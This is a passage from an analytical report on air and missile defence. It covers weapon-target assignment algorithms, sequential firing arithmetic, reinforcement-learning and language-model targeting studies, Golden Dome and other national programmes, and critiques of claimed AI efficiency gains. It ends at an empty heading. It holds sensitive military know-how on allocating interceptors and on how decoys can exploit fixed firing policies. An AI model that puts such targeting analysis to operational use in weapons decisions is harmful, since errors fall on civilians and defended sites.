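Exact methods have improved greatly. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2007) reports finding the best plan for up to 80 weapons and 80 targets, and a nearly optimal one for 200 of each within a few seconds. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) reports handling 10,000 of each on a laptop, and finding exact answers in seconds to problems that used to take hours. The size of a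 raid is therefore a weak reason to use machine learning, at least if the defender knows the values and probabilities and fires only once.

A quicker approach is to assign one interceptor at a time, always choosing the shot that prevents the most expected damage. In the example, this greedy rule picks A, then B, then A again, which is the best plan. The rule always finds the best plan when the interceptors are identical.

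The greedy rule, which takes the best single shot first, can fail badly when the weapons are of different types. For example, a crew might have one long-range interceptor and one gun, and face a drone and a ballistic missile that each threaten something worth 10. The interceptor has a 0.9 chance of stopping the drone and a 0.8 chance of stopping the missile, while the gun has a 0.8 chance against the drone and only 0.1 against the missile. The greedy rule fires the interceptor at the drone, which leaves the gun for the missile and gives an expected loss of 10. Firing the gun at the drone and the interceptor at the missile would reduce the expected loss to 4.

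Launchers can also divide the targets among themselves without a central computer, which an enemy could destroy or cut off. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each unit bids for the shot where it would prevent the most damage. The units pass bids to their neighbours and settle conflicts. They can accept bids for different targets at the same time because the total damage prevented is the sum of the damage prevented at each target. Units don't share the details of their weapons, which reduces the radio traffic that could reveal their positions. Mammadov and colleagues report that, in simulations, the method produced better assignments with less communication than two earlier distributed methods.

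### Firing, checking and firing again

The defender can save interceptors by firing them one at a time. If each shot has a 0.7 chance of destroying its target, firing two together at one threat gives a 0.91 chance of destroying it and always uses two interceptors. If the crew fires one, checks the result and fires again only after a miss, the chance is still 0.91, but the crew needs the second interceptor only 30% of the time and so uses 1.3 on average. Against 100 such threats, that would take about 130 interceptors instead of 200.

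In general, a crew that is willing to fire up to n times uses on average

(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p

interceptors, where p is the chance that one shot succeeds. Norkin gives a different formula, which would put the average at 1.12 in this example, because it leaves out the case in which every shot misses.

The saving could be larger for the 44 US interceptors that guard against ICBMs. If each has a 0.55 chance of hitting, based on their test record of 11 hits in 20, firing up to four one at a time and stopping after a hit would use about 1.7 per suspicious object instead of four. The stock would last for about 25 objects instead of 11, although the United States has not yet tested this method.

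Faster decisions help because they can leave time for a second shot. Suppose a rocket lands 40 seconds after launch. Detecting it and deciding to fire takes 10 seconds, the interceptor flies for 12, checking whether it hit takes 4, and a second interceptor flies for another 12, arriving 38 seconds after launch. If the decision took five seconds longer, the second interceptor would arrive too late, and the crew would have to fire two at the start to keep the same chance of success. Deciding five seconds sooner therefore saves 0.7 of an interceptor per rocket on average. It may save none against a threat that takes hours to arrive.

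The calculation also assumes that the shots are independent. If both interceptors rely on the same wrong track, both will miss. If one attack in ten had a fault like this, and a single shot still succeeded 70% of the time overall, two shots would succeed 86% of the time rather than 91%. Firing them one after the other may give the crew a chance to notice and correct the fault.

The crew must also judge correctly whether the first shot hit. If it mistook one miss in ten for a hit, it would sometimes hold back a needed second shot, and the chance of success would fall from 91% to 89%. If it mistook hits for misses, it would waste interceptors on debris.

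With many threats at once, the crew also has to decide where to aim each new round of shots. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models a defender who fires a fixed number of interceptors per round and learns only at the end of the round which threats have survived. Exact planning becomes slow again because the planner has to prepare for every possible group of survivors, and with 30 threats there are more than a billion.

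Chen and colleagues therefore tested simple rules. With two to seven threats, where they could still calculate the best plan, greedy rules came within about 1% of it on average. Spreading the shots evenly came within 15%, although it ignores how hard each threat is to hit. Even spreading is the best plan if all threats are equally hard to hit, and it can still be used against a new weapon whose hit probability is unknown. With 10 to 30 threats, the exact calculation took too long, so the team could only compare the rules with one another.

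### Learning from simulated attacks

In reinforcement learning, a program goes through many simulated attacks, receives a penalty for damage and gradually shifts towards choices that reduce the penalty. *Intelligent air defense task assignment based on hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2022) gives one reason for using this method in air defence: it does not need an accurate mathematical model of the battle. But it does need a simulator, and any mistake in the simulator can distort the program's choices.

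In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, Palmas (2025) trained a program to use four weapons to defend three zones, with values of 2, 5 and 10, against 50 drones. The program repeatedly chose one drone for each weapon to target. Its penalty for each drone that hit a zone was the drone's explosive power multiplied by the zone's value. Training ran for 80 million steps. It went about ten times faster when Palmas stopped the program from choosing drones that it had already destroyed or that had landed.

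Palmas then compared the trained program with a hand-written rule over 500 simulated attacks. The drones did 40.7% of the damage they would have done if all of them had got through, compared with 52.1% under the rule, a reduction of about 22%. The weapons also spent more of their time locked on to a target, 67% against 53%.

The hand-written rule was a weak baseline, though. As printed, it divides a drone's distance from each of the three zones by that zone's value and radius, adds up the results, and gives priority to drones with a low total. Dividing by value wrongly makes closeness to a valuable zone count for less. Distance from the least valuable zone counts ten times as much as distance from the most valuable one. The rule also ignores the drone's speed and how far each weapon has to turn. A sensible rule might have closed much of the gap.

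The experiment also cannot show that reinforcement learning saves interceptors. The simulated weapons need half a second to reload, but ammunition is unlimited and firing carries no penalty. The trained program used its weapons more than the rule did, 63% against 55%. The drones followed preset routes and never reacted to the defence. Palmas intends the program to advise a crew rather than replace it, but the fastest drones in the simulation could reach a zone in under five seconds, which would leave a person almost no time to review its choices.

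Autenrieb and Ostermann, who work at the German Aerospace Center, tried a large language model instead. They argue that reinforcement learning needs too much training data and is too hard to interpret for safety-critical systems. Their software regularly sends the language model the positions and speeds of the interceptors and threats, and the priority of each defended site. The model assigns interceptors to threats, and ordinary guidance software steers the interceptors until the next assignment. They report that in simulation this improved prioritisation and reduced switching between targets.

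Autenrieb and Ostermann consider preset weights for distance, speed and priority unreliable when the scenario changes. A language model doesn't need these weights set in advance, but it still has to trade the factors off against one another. Its trade-offs are hidden in its internal numbers, so an engineer can't read and dispute them like the weights in a formula. The simulation also assumes a central coordinator that has complete location data, but a real defence may have lost some of its radars.

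### Who sets the values

Every method that minimises expected loss needs someone to decide what each defended place is worth. In the example with three interceptors, B gets one as long as its value is above 0.9. If a planner valued B at 0.8, the software would fire all three at A and leave B undefended. The calculation would be the same whether B was an empty warehouse or a village. Palmas simply chose the values 2, 5 and 10, which is fine for an experiment, but in a real defence the choice would be political and moral.

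The value at risk also depends on where the threat will land, and a cruise missile can turn towards another target after the crew has fired an interceptor.

The best allocation also depends on the objective. A defender might prefer to maximise the chance of stopping every threat, for instance if any of them could be nuclear. In the example, firing two interceptors at either target and one at the other would stop both threats 64% of the time. The values no longer affect the choice. A planner can also set a minimum chance of stopping each threat, as Norkin proposes. Requiring 90% for each of the two threats would take four interceptors, so with three there would be no acceptable plan. That may be useful to know before an attack, but during one the software would need a fallback.

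Other objectives contain trade-offs that are harder to see. *Joint optimization of detection, task allocation, and path planning* scores a defence with

J = N − αB + βD,

where N is the number of threats intercepted, B is the number that break through, and D is the average distance from the centre at which the interceptions happen. The designers choose the weights α and β. If α is 1 and β is 0.01 per metre, turning an interception into a breakthrough costs 2 points, and so does making the average interception 200 metres closer to the centre. The average covers only the threats that the defender stops. A plan could therefore improve its score on distance by ignoring a threat that it could stop only at the last moment.

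### Saving interceptors for the next attack

A plan that minimises the loss from one attack will use every interceptor that helps at all. One remedy is to add a penalty for each shot, as Norkin and Mammadov and colleagues both do. In the example, the third interceptor reduces the expected loss by 2.1, so the defender should keep it if the penalty is higher. With a penalty of 3, the defender should fire only one interceptor, at A, and let B through. The penalty has to be in the same units as the value of the defended places, so someone has to decide how many interceptors a building is worth.

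During a war, the purchase price is a poor guide to the value of saving an interceptor, because the defender may be unable to buy more in time. The value depends instead on the damage the interceptor could prevent later. If a later threat to something worth 10 would otherwise go unopposed, a saved interceptor would cut the expected loss by 7. Saving it is therefore better than firing it now if the chance of such a threat is above 30%. That chance depends on the enemy's plans and remaining stocks, which the defender cannot learn from radar data.

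Chen and colleagues study how to avoid wasting shots on threats already destroyed, which helps preserve stocks. But in their model, the defender must fire its full allowance every round while any threat survives, and all the threats are present from the start. The model therefore cannot be used to work out how many interceptors to hold back for a second wave.

### How an enemy can exploit a fixed policy

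An enemy who knows how the software divides interceptors among targets can design an attack to exploit it. Suppose the attacker in the example adds a cheap decoy that looks like another threat worth 10. The software would fire one interceptor at A, one at the decoy and one at B. The expected loss from the two real threats would double from 2.1 to 4.2, even though the software had chosen the best plan given its information. The enemy might also learn which places the defender values least and attack those.

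An attacker can do this without stealing the software, since several small raids may reveal which threats the defence engages first and how many interceptors it fires at each. Reinforcement learning doesn't solve this by itself, because a program trained against fixed routes has had no practice against an enemy who adapts. Palmas lists decoys and coordinated groups of drones as future work. Some researchers instead use game theory, in which the defender plans assuming the attacker will respond. Mammadov and colleagues cite one such model, which chooses where to place missile batteries based on the attacker's expected strategy.

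A defender can also vary its choices at random, though this raises the expected loss in each raid. In the original example, using the one-two split a quarter of the time would raise it from 2.1 to about 2.4. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the enemy has already worked out, which the defender may not know.

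## Where is AI used in these systems today, and what does it decide?

The machine-learning software that militaries have disclosed mostly detects threats or recommends shots, and a crew gives the order to fire. Systems that act without waiting for a person are much older and follow fixed rules. US officials want crews to be able to switch the planned Golden Dome shield to full automation during a heavy attack, but that system is still in testing. It is hard to tell which programmes use machine learning because officials and companies call both learned models and fixed rules "AI", often without saying which they mean.

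| Programme | What the software does | Learned or rule-based | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ground software for US missile-warning satellites | Reports launches | Partly learned, according to its maker | In service since 2025 |
| US interceptors against ICBMs | Merges tracks for the crew; after launch, the kill vehicle picks out its target | Rules | In service |
| US Army's Integrated Battle Command System | Combines radar tracks and links them to launchers | Not stated | Entering service |
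| AI fire control for the same system | Would recommend shots and might fire | Not stated | Planned |
| Golden Dome's command network | Would combine sensor data, recommend shots and, if the crew allows, fire | Not stated | In tests |
| Defense Innovation Unit's threat alerts | Would report threats with confidence scores | Probably learned | Planned |
| Lockheed Martin's battle manager for Guam | Recommends shots | "AI", method not stated | Shown in simulation |
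| Ukraine's analysis of Russian missile attacks | Reports | "AI", method not stated | In use |
| Ukraine's single command network | Would recommend decisions | "AI", method not stated | Planned |
| Israel's public alerts | Sends warnings without waiting for a person | Rules | In service |

### Early warning

The clearest case of machine learning in service is the early warning software that the Space Force accepted at Buckley in 2025. Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025) reports that target warning already has some AI elements, but does not describe them.

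The Defense Innovation Unit's planned alert software would look for "predictive threat behaviors" as well as track objects, according to Military Times. Bidders must show that their software detects and identifies events faster and more accurately than existing systems. This comparison is a better test than a demonstration alone, provided the unit also counts false alarms.

Some military planners want warning before a launch, which they call "left of launch" because it comes earlier on a timeline. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, an essay that draws on government documents and contracting records, argues that US forces are adding AI to systems that predict when an enemy will launch a nuclear weapon. Prediction is much harder to check than detection. When a satellite detects an engine plume, it has recorded a physical event that a radar can confirm a few minutes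 later. A prediction relies on indirect signs, such as movements around a launch site, and if no launch follows, nobody may know whether the enemy had planned one.

### The Army's battle command system

The Integrated Battle Command System, which links batteries to distant radars, replaces the older command systems in Patriot and THAAD units, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army and the Golden Dome Program* (2026). The Army has 15 Patriot battalions and eight THAAD batteries, so AI added to this system could eventually be used in all of them.

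In March 2025 Major General Frank Lozano, then in charge of the Army's missile programmes, told Defense News that he wanted more AI in fire control, more remotely operated equipment and more autonomous systems. A launcher at the time had a crew of at least two or three soldiers. For Golden Dome, the Army might put missiles in containers or in the ground, test them remotely and send someone to check them every couple of weeks.

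Even if a launcher has no crew, a crew elsewhere can still order the shot. The Army's plans for fire control affect the decision to fire more directly. Lozano said that the Army would first list what each operator does at each console and identify the data behind each action. It would then write a "decision rubric" for getting from the data to a decision, and code "AI algorithms" to apply it. At certain trigger points, the software would have to return the decision to a person.

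If programmers code the rubric directly, the result will be fixed-rule automation, whatever the Army calls it. If they instead train a model, for example on the recorded choices of experienced crews, the Army will also have to test it in conditions absent from its training. In either case, the points where the software hands decisions back to people need care, because it can return only the decisions it recognises as beyond its authority.

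The Army had also begun talks with the defence technology company Anduril, which had just bought the business that writes the system's fire control software. The Army expected to spend another six to nine months working out what to ask industry for. By August 2026 it had chosen an existing unit, roughly the size of a battalion, as its first contribution to Golden Dome. The Congressional Research Service adds that the Army plans extensive experiments with the unit but has not named it or the systems it will operate.

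### What people call AI

Other uses of the term "AI" are even looser. Major Dwight Hicks, a strategy officer at the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, told Defense One that AI could help with rearming, for example by automatically counting the missiles a launcher had fired and triggering a delivery of new ones. A simple counter with a set threshold could do this. Lozano's wish list likewise included software to check that a system's clock agrees with satellite time.

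Automation has already brought some of the benefits that officials now expect from AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that engineers have updated some older US sensors so that they can track several types of threat at once and need fewer staff. Patriot and the US Navy's ship-based air defence system, Aegis, have had automatic modes for decades.

Descriptions of the human role can be just as unclear. In 2025 Dan Wald, director of AI at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, described moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" in fire control. But his example was software that only recommends interceptions, which would leave the person in the loop. Booz Allen has since won a contract to develop a prototype interceptor for Golden Dome, so it has an interest in how the human role is defined.

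The Pentagon's slides at a Golden Dome industry day that August listed an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept". Officials gave no details of what it would do.

### How Golden Dome fits together

President Trump ordered the Golden Dome shield in January 2025 to protect the United States from any foreign missile or other air attack. Earlier policy relied on interceptors to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea, and on the threat of nuclear retaliation to deter Russia and China. Golden Dome may use existing US satellites, radars and ICBM interceptors, along with Aegis, THAAD and Patriot. It may also add new weapons, including interceptors in orbit.

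Today each defence system usually comes as a package with its own sensor, interceptors and command post. Lieutenant General John Rafferty, head of the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, told reporters in October 2026 that Golden Dome would break up those packages, according to Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026). A commander could then use any sensor with the best-placed launcher in the country.

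This depends on the planned command network, which General Michael Guetlein, the programme's director, calls a "glue layer", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. The network would connect the Missile Defense Agency's command system, the Army's battle command system and an Air Force equivalent, according to the Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors. The companies building it include Anduril, Palantir, Scale AI, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon.

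People would run Golden Dome from three main operations centres, two in Colorado and one in Florida. In October 2026 planners still had to decide what each centre would do and where the centres should duplicate one another, according to ExecutiveGov's *JTF-Gold Adds Cyber Defense Mission for Golden Dome*.

### What AI would do in Golden Dome

Guetlein told a conference in August 2026 that Golden Dome uses AI mainly to combine data from many sensors, some of them commercial, allied or civilian. He said other tasks also require AI, including picking the best interceptor for each threat, guiding the engagement and checking whether the threat was destroyed. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* reports that he wants crews to be able to choose the level of automation, "from none to fully automated".

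His list does not show which tasks a learned model would perform. The case for machine learning is stronger for combining such varied data than for choosing interceptors, which ordinary optimisation already does well.

On 14 September 2026, Guetlein said that in peacetime the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" and the military can add automation as the threat speeds up. Other senior officers see a key role for AI in the command network, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*.

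Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme but object that Guetlein has described a slider for automation without saying who moves it. Someone has to decide whether the threat has accelerated, which shots the system may then take by itself, and which it must refuse. An enemy might also learn what makes the crew raise the setting. If the crew switched to full automation when there were many tracks, an attacker could send cheap decoys to trigger the switch and then exploit the software's fixed choices.

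They also argue that the government has bought sensors and interceptors but not the rules that connect them. This seems too strong if the rules include software, since companies are already building the command network. The argument is more convincing about the authority to fire, because a network can deliver a perfect track to the right launcher even if nobody has written down when that launcher may fire without a person's order.

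### What the tests have covered

Officials have described AI's role differently over time. In February 2026, Guetlein's deputy, Marcia Holmes, described a command network "powered by AI", according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome ‘affordability’ hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*. She said AI would sort large amounts of data and present options to decision-makers. Two months later, Guetlein (2026), in *On Fiscal Year 2027 Missile Defense Activities*, told the Senate about the companies building the network without mentioning AI. By August, he was calling AI part of the foundation.

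Nine companies gave a live demonstration of the network early in 2026. Guetlein said it showed the network was so far "comparable" to older Army and Missile Defense Agency systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome*. He did not discuss the details. That is a reasonable result for a new system that has to replace or connect working ones, but it is not evidence that AI improved anything.

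DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that Golden Dome's first large tests also focused on command-and-control software and new links between sensors and launchers. Any later automation will need these links, but a working link only shows that the data arrives. A test of automated firing would also have to include decoys, friendly aircraft, missing radars and conflicting tracks.

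Secrecy limits what outsiders can check. Guetlein said that hackers began attacking the programme's contractors two days after the Senate confirmed him in July 2025, and that Pentagon leaders then told the programme to "go silent". He has since briefed more than 350 companies individually in classified meetings.

### The schedule

Officials have set out these steps:

| Target date | Planned step |
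|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | Deliver a basic command network and demonstrate it to the president |
| Summer 2027 | Connect interceptors to the network |
| End of 2027 | Field an early version |
| 2028 | Complete the first stage |
| 2035 | Complete the full system |

The first stage is much narrower than Trump's order. It should deter an attack by a "rogue nation" or a surprise strike meant to kill the country's leaders, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests this stage could amount to the existing ICBM interceptors in Alaska with a few changes, such as added Patriot and THAAD batteries. Guetlein has not disclosed the design.

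The sensor schedule also suggests a modest first stage. In 2029, the Pentagon plans to begin global coverage with new low-orbit tracking satellites and start launching ten more satellites into a higher orbit. The 2028 version would therefore depend largely on sensors already in service. Any model trained on the older sensors would need new data and tests when the new satellites arrived.

Interceptors in orbit are further off. Twelve companies hold prototype contracts worth up to $3.2 billion, and all of them had passed the first of four tests by August 2026. The first test covers the design and its components, and only the fourth checks whether the interceptor works with the rest of Golden Dome. Guetlein says the Pentagon will not decide on production until companies have passed all four and shown that their interceptors are affordable.

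Space-based interceptors would make it harder to match interceptors to missiles. An interceptor in low orbit stays within reach of a given launch site for only seven to ten minutes, so the software would have to keep recalculating which ones were available. It would also have to choose between firing during the few minutes when a missile's engines burn and leaving the missile to later defences. A person could set the policy in advance but would have little time to review each shot.

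A lack of funding could delay all of this. The Pentagon asked for $17.5 billion for Golden Dome in the 2027 budget year, but 98% of that depended on a special budget bill that Congress had not passed. Guetlein warned in August that the programme would freeze without the bill, according to Defense Daily's *Without Reconciliation, ‘There Is No Golden Dome Because There Is No Funding’* (2026). He puts the total cost at about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that fully meets Trump's order, but Guetlein says he is not building that system.

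### Company projects

Guam, a US island territory in the Pacific, may get AI-assisted fire control before the mainland does. The Army expected in 2025 that its part of the island's new defence system would start operating in about 2027, and planned to adapt what it learned there for Golden Dome. In August 2026 Lockheed Martin (2026) announced that it had demonstrated a prototype "battle manager" for Guam in a simulation. The company says the software combines data from the island's planned weapons into one picture, applies AI and quickly recommends which shots to take. By this description, it is a tool for a crew.

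Northrop Grumman, which developed the Army's battle command system, announced in July 2026 that it would work with the AI company Camgian to add AI to air and missile defence. BAE Systems has a similar partnership with Scale AI. Military Times mentions both as signs of growing interest but does not describe what either pair of companies has built. Neither partnership is evidence that a military uses the resulting software.

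Northrop could offer such software for the battle command system, and Scale AI, which is already helping to build Golden Dome's command network, could use it there. In either case, it would matter most whether the software only labels and ranks tracks for a crew or also sends orders to a launcher.

### Ukraine

Ukraine uses AI in a war with frequent air attacks, so it has a steady supply of real data that most countries lack. Its defence ministry founded an AI centre in March 2026. Hunder (2026), in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, reports that Ukrainian forces already use AI to analyse Russian missile attacks, help plan operations and fly drones at targets. Their command systems also contain AI tools.

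Hunder does not specify what Ukraine's analysis of missile attacks involves. Software might study past raids to find the routes that Russian missiles most often take, which would help commanders place their batteries. It might also track a raid in progress and advise on which missiles to engage, which would leave much less time to correct a mistake.

Danylo Tsvok, who heads the centre, wants a single system that recommends decisions to human commanders at every level, from front-line units to strategic command. He expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years if the fighting continues. A single system could combine air defence data with the army's other data, but it could also spread a false track further.

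Ukraine's defence against drones also depends on cheaper equipment. Thousands of microphones listen for the engines of Russian attack drones, and software uses the sounds to estimate their routes and alert gun crews. Ukrainian forces also fly small interceptor drones into the attackers. A pilot usually steers by video, but on some models software can recognise the target in the camera image and take over for the last part of the flight. This use of AI is narrow because the pilot has already chosen the target. Pilots still fly most of Ukraine's drones of all kinds.

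### Israel

Israel's Home Front Command, which warns civilians of attacks, lets software act more freely than any US peacetime plan does. A radar detection can trigger a public alert within seconds without human approval. Gopalaswamy and Dant explain that this works because people wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. They recommend the same approach for Golden Dome's orbital interceptors.

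The comparison supports writing rules early, but it doesn't show that automatic firing would be equally safe. A mistaken interception can do far more harm than a mistaken siren. Israel has also been able to check its rules against many real attacks. The United States has never faced a mass ICBM attack, so it would have to test its rules mostly in simulation.

The press often cites Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, as an example of AI. It is best known for calculating where each rocket will land, so that the crew can save interceptors by ignoring rockets that will hit open ground. Once a rocket's engine stops, the basic calculation requires a good radar track, the laws of motion and a map of populated areas, but no machine-learning model. Such a model might help with a target that turns.

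### India, NATO, Russia and China

India's army connects its radars and air defence weapons through a network called Akashteer, which it used in the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025. The Indian government describes Akashteer as an automated control and reporting system. That description fits a system that follows fixed rules at least as well as one that uses machine learning.

NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven system in 2025 for the command that runs its military operations. Maven uses AI to combine intelligence and help staff find targets. It serves military operations in general, so the purchase is not evidence that machine-learning software directs the alliance's air defences.

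In the 1980s, Soviet automated command posts divided targets among missile batteries, and Russia still uses their successors. Chinese researchers publish work on machine learning for radar detection and weapon assignment, including tests on real radar data. Their papers show what China could build, but a method that works on recorded data may never be used in a missile battery.

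## What efficiency gains are claimed, and what evidence supports them?

Companies and officials make five claims for AI in air and missile defence: quicker decisions, more threats handled at once, fewer false alarms, fewer interceptors used and smaller crews. Most of those making the claims sell the software or run the programmes that would buy it. The claim of quicker decisions has the best support, but that support comes mainly from a planning exercise in which nobody had to shoot down a missile. The high interception rates in the 2025 and 2026 wars with Iran suggest that the defences worked well, but they don't show how much AI contributed. No military appears to have published a measured comparison of the same defence with and without AI.

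### The claims and who makes them

Lockheed Martin says its battle-management software for Guam speeds up decisions. According to the company, crews now work with documents, voice calls, text messages and manual calculations, which the software replaces with AI-driven shot selection based on thousands of simulations. The company gives no decision times for crews with or without the software, and it had an interest in the claim because it was competing in an Army evaluation at the time. Some of the speed would come from putting all the data on one screen, which needs no machine learning. The company uses the heading "Fielded in one week", although the software ran in an Army laboratory in Texas.

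The claim that AI can help handle more threats rests on the size of a possible attack. An attendee at the Golden Dome industry day in 2025 told Defense One that the United States might face hundreds of missiles from Russia or China, instead of a dozen or so from North Korea or Iran, and that AI could sort through them much faster than a person. Most attendees worked in the space and missile defence sectors, and many of the companies there hoped for contracts. Lockheed Martin says its prototype continuously examined hundreds of tracks. Stopping that many missiles would be much harder, because the United States has 44 interceptors against ICBMs and could destroy at most 44 warheads, however fast its software was.

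Rahman, a doctoral student, makes the clearest claim about false alarms. Companies tend to promise greater sensitivity instead, as SciTec did, but greater sensitivity can cause more false alarms. The best support for Rahman's claim comes from detector research such as Bauw's, although that research covers only one step of radar processing and uses simulated signals.

Lockheed Martin also claims its software saves interceptors. Tiffany Marr, who directs its command software work, says recommending the best weapon for each threat lets commanders "preserve ammunition". The company's interests are mixed, because it makes Patriot and THAAD interceptors and earns money when militaries replace them. The claim is plausible, since a quicker decision can leave time to fire one interceptor and check the result before firing another. But extra time from any other source, such as a better radar, would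 help in the same way.

The Army and its contractors claim that AI will reduce crew sizes. In Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025), Major General Frank Lozano said that AI-enabled fire control would "help us reduce the manpower footprint", and Dan Wald of Booz Allen Hamilton described a reduction from a dozen people to two. Wald's company sells AI services to the military, and Lozano runs programmes that would buy the software. According to MeriTalk's *Army Nears Release of 2040 Missile Defense Plan*, the Army's planned strategy for 2040 also aims to reduce the burden on operators. That need not mean fewer people, since the Army could keep the same crew and give each person more time to check the software's work.

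Smaller crews also have less time to check each track in a large attack. If 200 tracks appeared over ten minutes and the crew divided them equally, twelve people would have 36 seconds for each track, while two people would have six. Wald's crew of two could therefore work only if the software handled most tracks without a careful check by a person.

Lozano was cautious about the timing. In October 2025 he told an Army conference that "in the near-term, we continue to wait for technology to completely catch up", according to Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* (2025). The article explains that language models could not yet reason about space, follow a battle in real time and give a soldier a plan to act on. Lozano still expected the Army to eventually need fewer people, and for less time.

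By July 2026 he was sending companies that offered AI fire control to an Army laboratory before he would meet them. He said in CSIS's *Strategic Landpower Dialogue* (2026) that they had to show their software could exchange data with the Army's systems before he would discuss how well it performed and what it cost. This order is sensible because the Army had found that equipment sold as compatible often failed to work together in the field. But passing the data-exchange check does not show whether the software makes good decisions.

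### What two simulations assumed

Jones and colleagues, four master's students at the US Naval Postgraduate School, tried to estimate how much time automation could save. They split the engagement cycle into 17 steps, such as classifying the target and issuing orders, and simulated a single incoming threat. They ran each scenario 1,000 times, with small random changes in how long the steps took.

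| Threat | Time available | Who decides | Threats defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| WZ-8 drone, detected from very far away | 58.7 minutes | People only | 100% |
| DF-21D missile | 9.7 minutes | Software and people, with people keeping the riskier decisions | 0% |
| DF-21D missile | 9.7 minutes | Software and people, with more automation in six steps | 100% |
| DF-17 hypersonic missile | 1.5 minutes | Software only | 83.5% |

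The students never measured how fast people or software work, so their results give less support for automation than they appear to. They divided the 58.7 minutes that the drone allows by 17 steps and used the result, 3.45 minutes per step, as the speed of an unaided crew. The crew defeats the drone because the students set the crew's speed to fit the drone's flight. They set the speed of full automation in the same way, dividing the hypersonic missile's 1.5 minutes by 17 to get about five seconds per step. The software's apparent 97% time saving therefore reflects only the difference between the flight times of the drone and the missile.

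The students did not run the human-only crew against either missile. At 3.45 minutes per step, it would have completed only two of the 17 steps before the DF-21D arrived. A real crew under attack might work much faster. The students recommend collecting real decision times, which would be the most useful follow-up.

Their two tests against the DF-21D are more informative because they show where the time savings in the model come from. The students first rated the risk of automating each step and left more of the riskier decisions to people. With this setup, the defence failed in all 1,000 runs, with the missile landing while the crew was still choosing how to attack it. The defence succeeded every time after the students increased automation in six of the steps, including the two they had rated most dangerous to automate (checking whether friendly forces were nearby and choosing the attack).

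The model does not penalise mistakes in either step. It assumes that the defence always detects the threat and every interceptor hits, and measures only whether the defence finishes in time. Automation that led to a friendly aircraft being shot down a minute sooner would therefore count as an improvement. The students do warn that some threats might require more automation than military rules allow. The model also includes only one threat, so it can't show whether AI helps against a mass attack or saves interceptors.

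Rahman simulated a mass attack, again without data from real systems. He assumed that a defence with AI would stop each missile with a probability of 0.8, and a defence without AI with a probability of 0.5. For each of 100 missiles, the computer drew a random number to decide whether the defence stopped it. The defence with AI stopped 70 missiles and the one without AI stopped 55.

The simulation is equivalent to tossing a coin with weights that Rahman chose. On average it would produce 80 and 50, and a result as low as 70 would occur in only about one run in a hundred. Running it many times would only bring the average closer to the numbers he started with.

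Rahman also reports t-tests, which estimate whether chance could explain a difference between two sets of measurements. The p-values for detection time, false alarms and interceptions are all tiny, meaning that chance is a very unlikely explanation. But a t-test will find a difference whenever a researcher gives two simulated systems different averages and draws enough samples, and this doesn't show that real systems differ in the same way. The false alarm result is even inconsistent with the error rates he had assumed. He also assumed that AI would halve the crew's workload, so his article doesn't support the claim about smaller crews either.

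### An experiment with real people

The US Air Force has compared people with software, although on planning problems rather than missile defence. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes an experiment in Las Vegas in September 2025 with military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. Six companies and one Air Force team supplied the software. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship.

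People took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and evaluators judged 48% of the plans workable. The software was up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's plans were workable. Henley works in Air Force public affairs, and the figures come from Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme. But the figures are real measurements, so they are better evidence of quicker decisions than either simulation.

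Ohlund himself explained several limits of the experiment in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. Most participants knew air operations best, and one had only two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand. People forgot parts of these under pressure, while the best tools retained them. The company behind the best tool had also reformatted the documents and spreadsheets so its software could use them. An air defence crew in a sudden attack would have no time for such preparation.

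The 97% figure also comes from the best of several tools, while the 48% figure describes the human participants in general. A fairer comparison would be between the best tool and the best human team, or between an average tool and an average team. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

Speeding up one task may have little effect on the whole process. In the Air Force's framework, proposing plans is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. If all 13 took equally long, cutting the time for one of them by 90% would save only about 7% of the total.

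An earlier round of the experiment shows why the number of options is a poor measure of quality. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* that software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people did. DefenseScoop reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software made errors about as often as people did. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, although Ohlund said a single correction would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones. The tools ranked their recommendations, so nobody had to read them all, but a crew would still need to know whether the top one was valid.

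### A trial against live missiles

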